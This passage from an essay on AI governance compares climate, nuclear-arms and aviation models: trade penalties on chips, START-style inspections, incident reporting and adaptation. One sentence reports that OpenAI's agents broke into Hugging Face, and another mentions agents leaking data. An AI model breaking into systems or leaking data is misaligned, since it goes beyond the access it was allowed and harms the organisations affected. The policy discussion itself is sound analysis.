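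Trade penalties would be easier to apply to hardware than to AI services, which cross borders over the internet. Countries can't build advanced chips without equipment from a handful of suppliers, so members could refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement. Barnett would also keep chipmaking equipment away from countries unlikely to accept future inspections. But these controls give the excluded countries a strong reason to develop their own chips, and the penalty stops working once several succeed.

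The bigger problem is who would punish the United States or China. The Montreal Protocol's penalties worked when the United States, the world's largest economy, supported the treaty. The proposed carbon price on ships also had penalties, but the United States fought it by threatening tariffs. A Montreal-style AI agreement therefore depends on American and Chinese political will at the start. Trade penalties could then help bring in other countries.

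### Nuclear and aviation models

Newman suggests that limits on nuclear weapons may be a better guide for governing AI than climate policy, because safe alternatives to nuclear weapons and advanced AI are unlikely to win on price. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. The treaties are encouraging evidence about politics, because both governments accepted these intrusive checks when they thought an unlimited race was worse.

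The nuclear record is less encouraging about technology. Inspectors can count missiles, and enriching uranium has stayed expensive and hard to hide. A country that destroys a warhead can show the pieces, but nobody knows how to prove that every copy of an AI model has been deleted. The nuclear approach therefore suits chips and data centres much better than finished models. It is most useful before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards inspectors would have to watch every small computer cluster that could run it.

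Aviation is closer to ordinary product regulation. Regulators certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers, and investigators publish the causes of crashes so that other airlines can avoid similar ones. There is also a trade penalty, since the United States doesn't let airlines add American routes if their home country's safety oversight falls below international standards. AI regulators could copy most of this, and incident reporting is probably the easiest place to start.

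Aviation became safe over decades by learning from many crashes that each killed at most a few hundred people. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, while an AI model can be out of date within months. Rules like aviation's would suit AI failures that are frequent and limited, like agents that leak data, but investigating a failure that might happen only once would come too late to prevent it.

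### Being ready before the next shock

Newman's main advice from climate policy is to "play the long game". The Inflation Reduction Act could be large and detailed because organisations had spent years designing policies and getting to know legislators. Newman argues that people worried about AI should do the same, and that their coalition should include those concerned about lost jobs or fake videos as well as those who fear extinction. Schwab similarly advises campaigners to work through existing political networks, because AI is likely to develop too quickly for them to build trust from scratch.

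The record supports the advice to prepare more than the advice to be patient. France could order reactors within months of the 1973 oil shock because EDF already had a design it could build. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Congress had drafts but no bill that both parties were ready to pass. Newman wrote in 2023 that the most serious risks would come in the middle and long run. Climate campaigners took decades to change public opinion, and governments may not have that long with AI. The Inflation Reduction Act also shows that a well-designed law can pass in a brief political opening and be undone in the next.

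Much of what Barnett recommends now is preparation of this kind. Governments would track chips, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, protect whistleblowers, and exchange information with China. These measures would keep stricter options open and impose fairly little burden, without stopping anyone from training a model. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore support them more easily.

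### Adapting to AI that spreads anyway

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They want society to rely on many defences, including making the models themselves safe, and they call resilience the most neglected. In climate terms, they put more weight on adaptation, such as sea walls and heat-resistant crops.

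Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. New drugs, for example, still have to go through years of clinical trials, however quickly AI finds them. They would reform the institutions, perhaps by letting computer simulations replace some of the testing, and don't see slow change as a reason to protect every existing rule.

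Adaptation has a political advantage because whoever pays for it usually gets the benefit. A hospital that repairs its software is safer even if no other hospital does the same, much as a Pakistani household with solar panels has power whatever its neighbours do. Cheaper AI also helps, since the hospital can use it to find the flaws. Open models lag behind closed ones, so defenders have a few months to use the best tools before attackers can download something similar.

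The weakness of this approach is speed. If organisations adapt slowly, they will also be slow to install defences, and a lag of three to seven months is short for a hospital that takes a year to replace its computers. Kapoor and colleagues are less worried about a sudden leap, because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by AI agents. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models, and a different result would weaken the case for relying mainly on adaptation.
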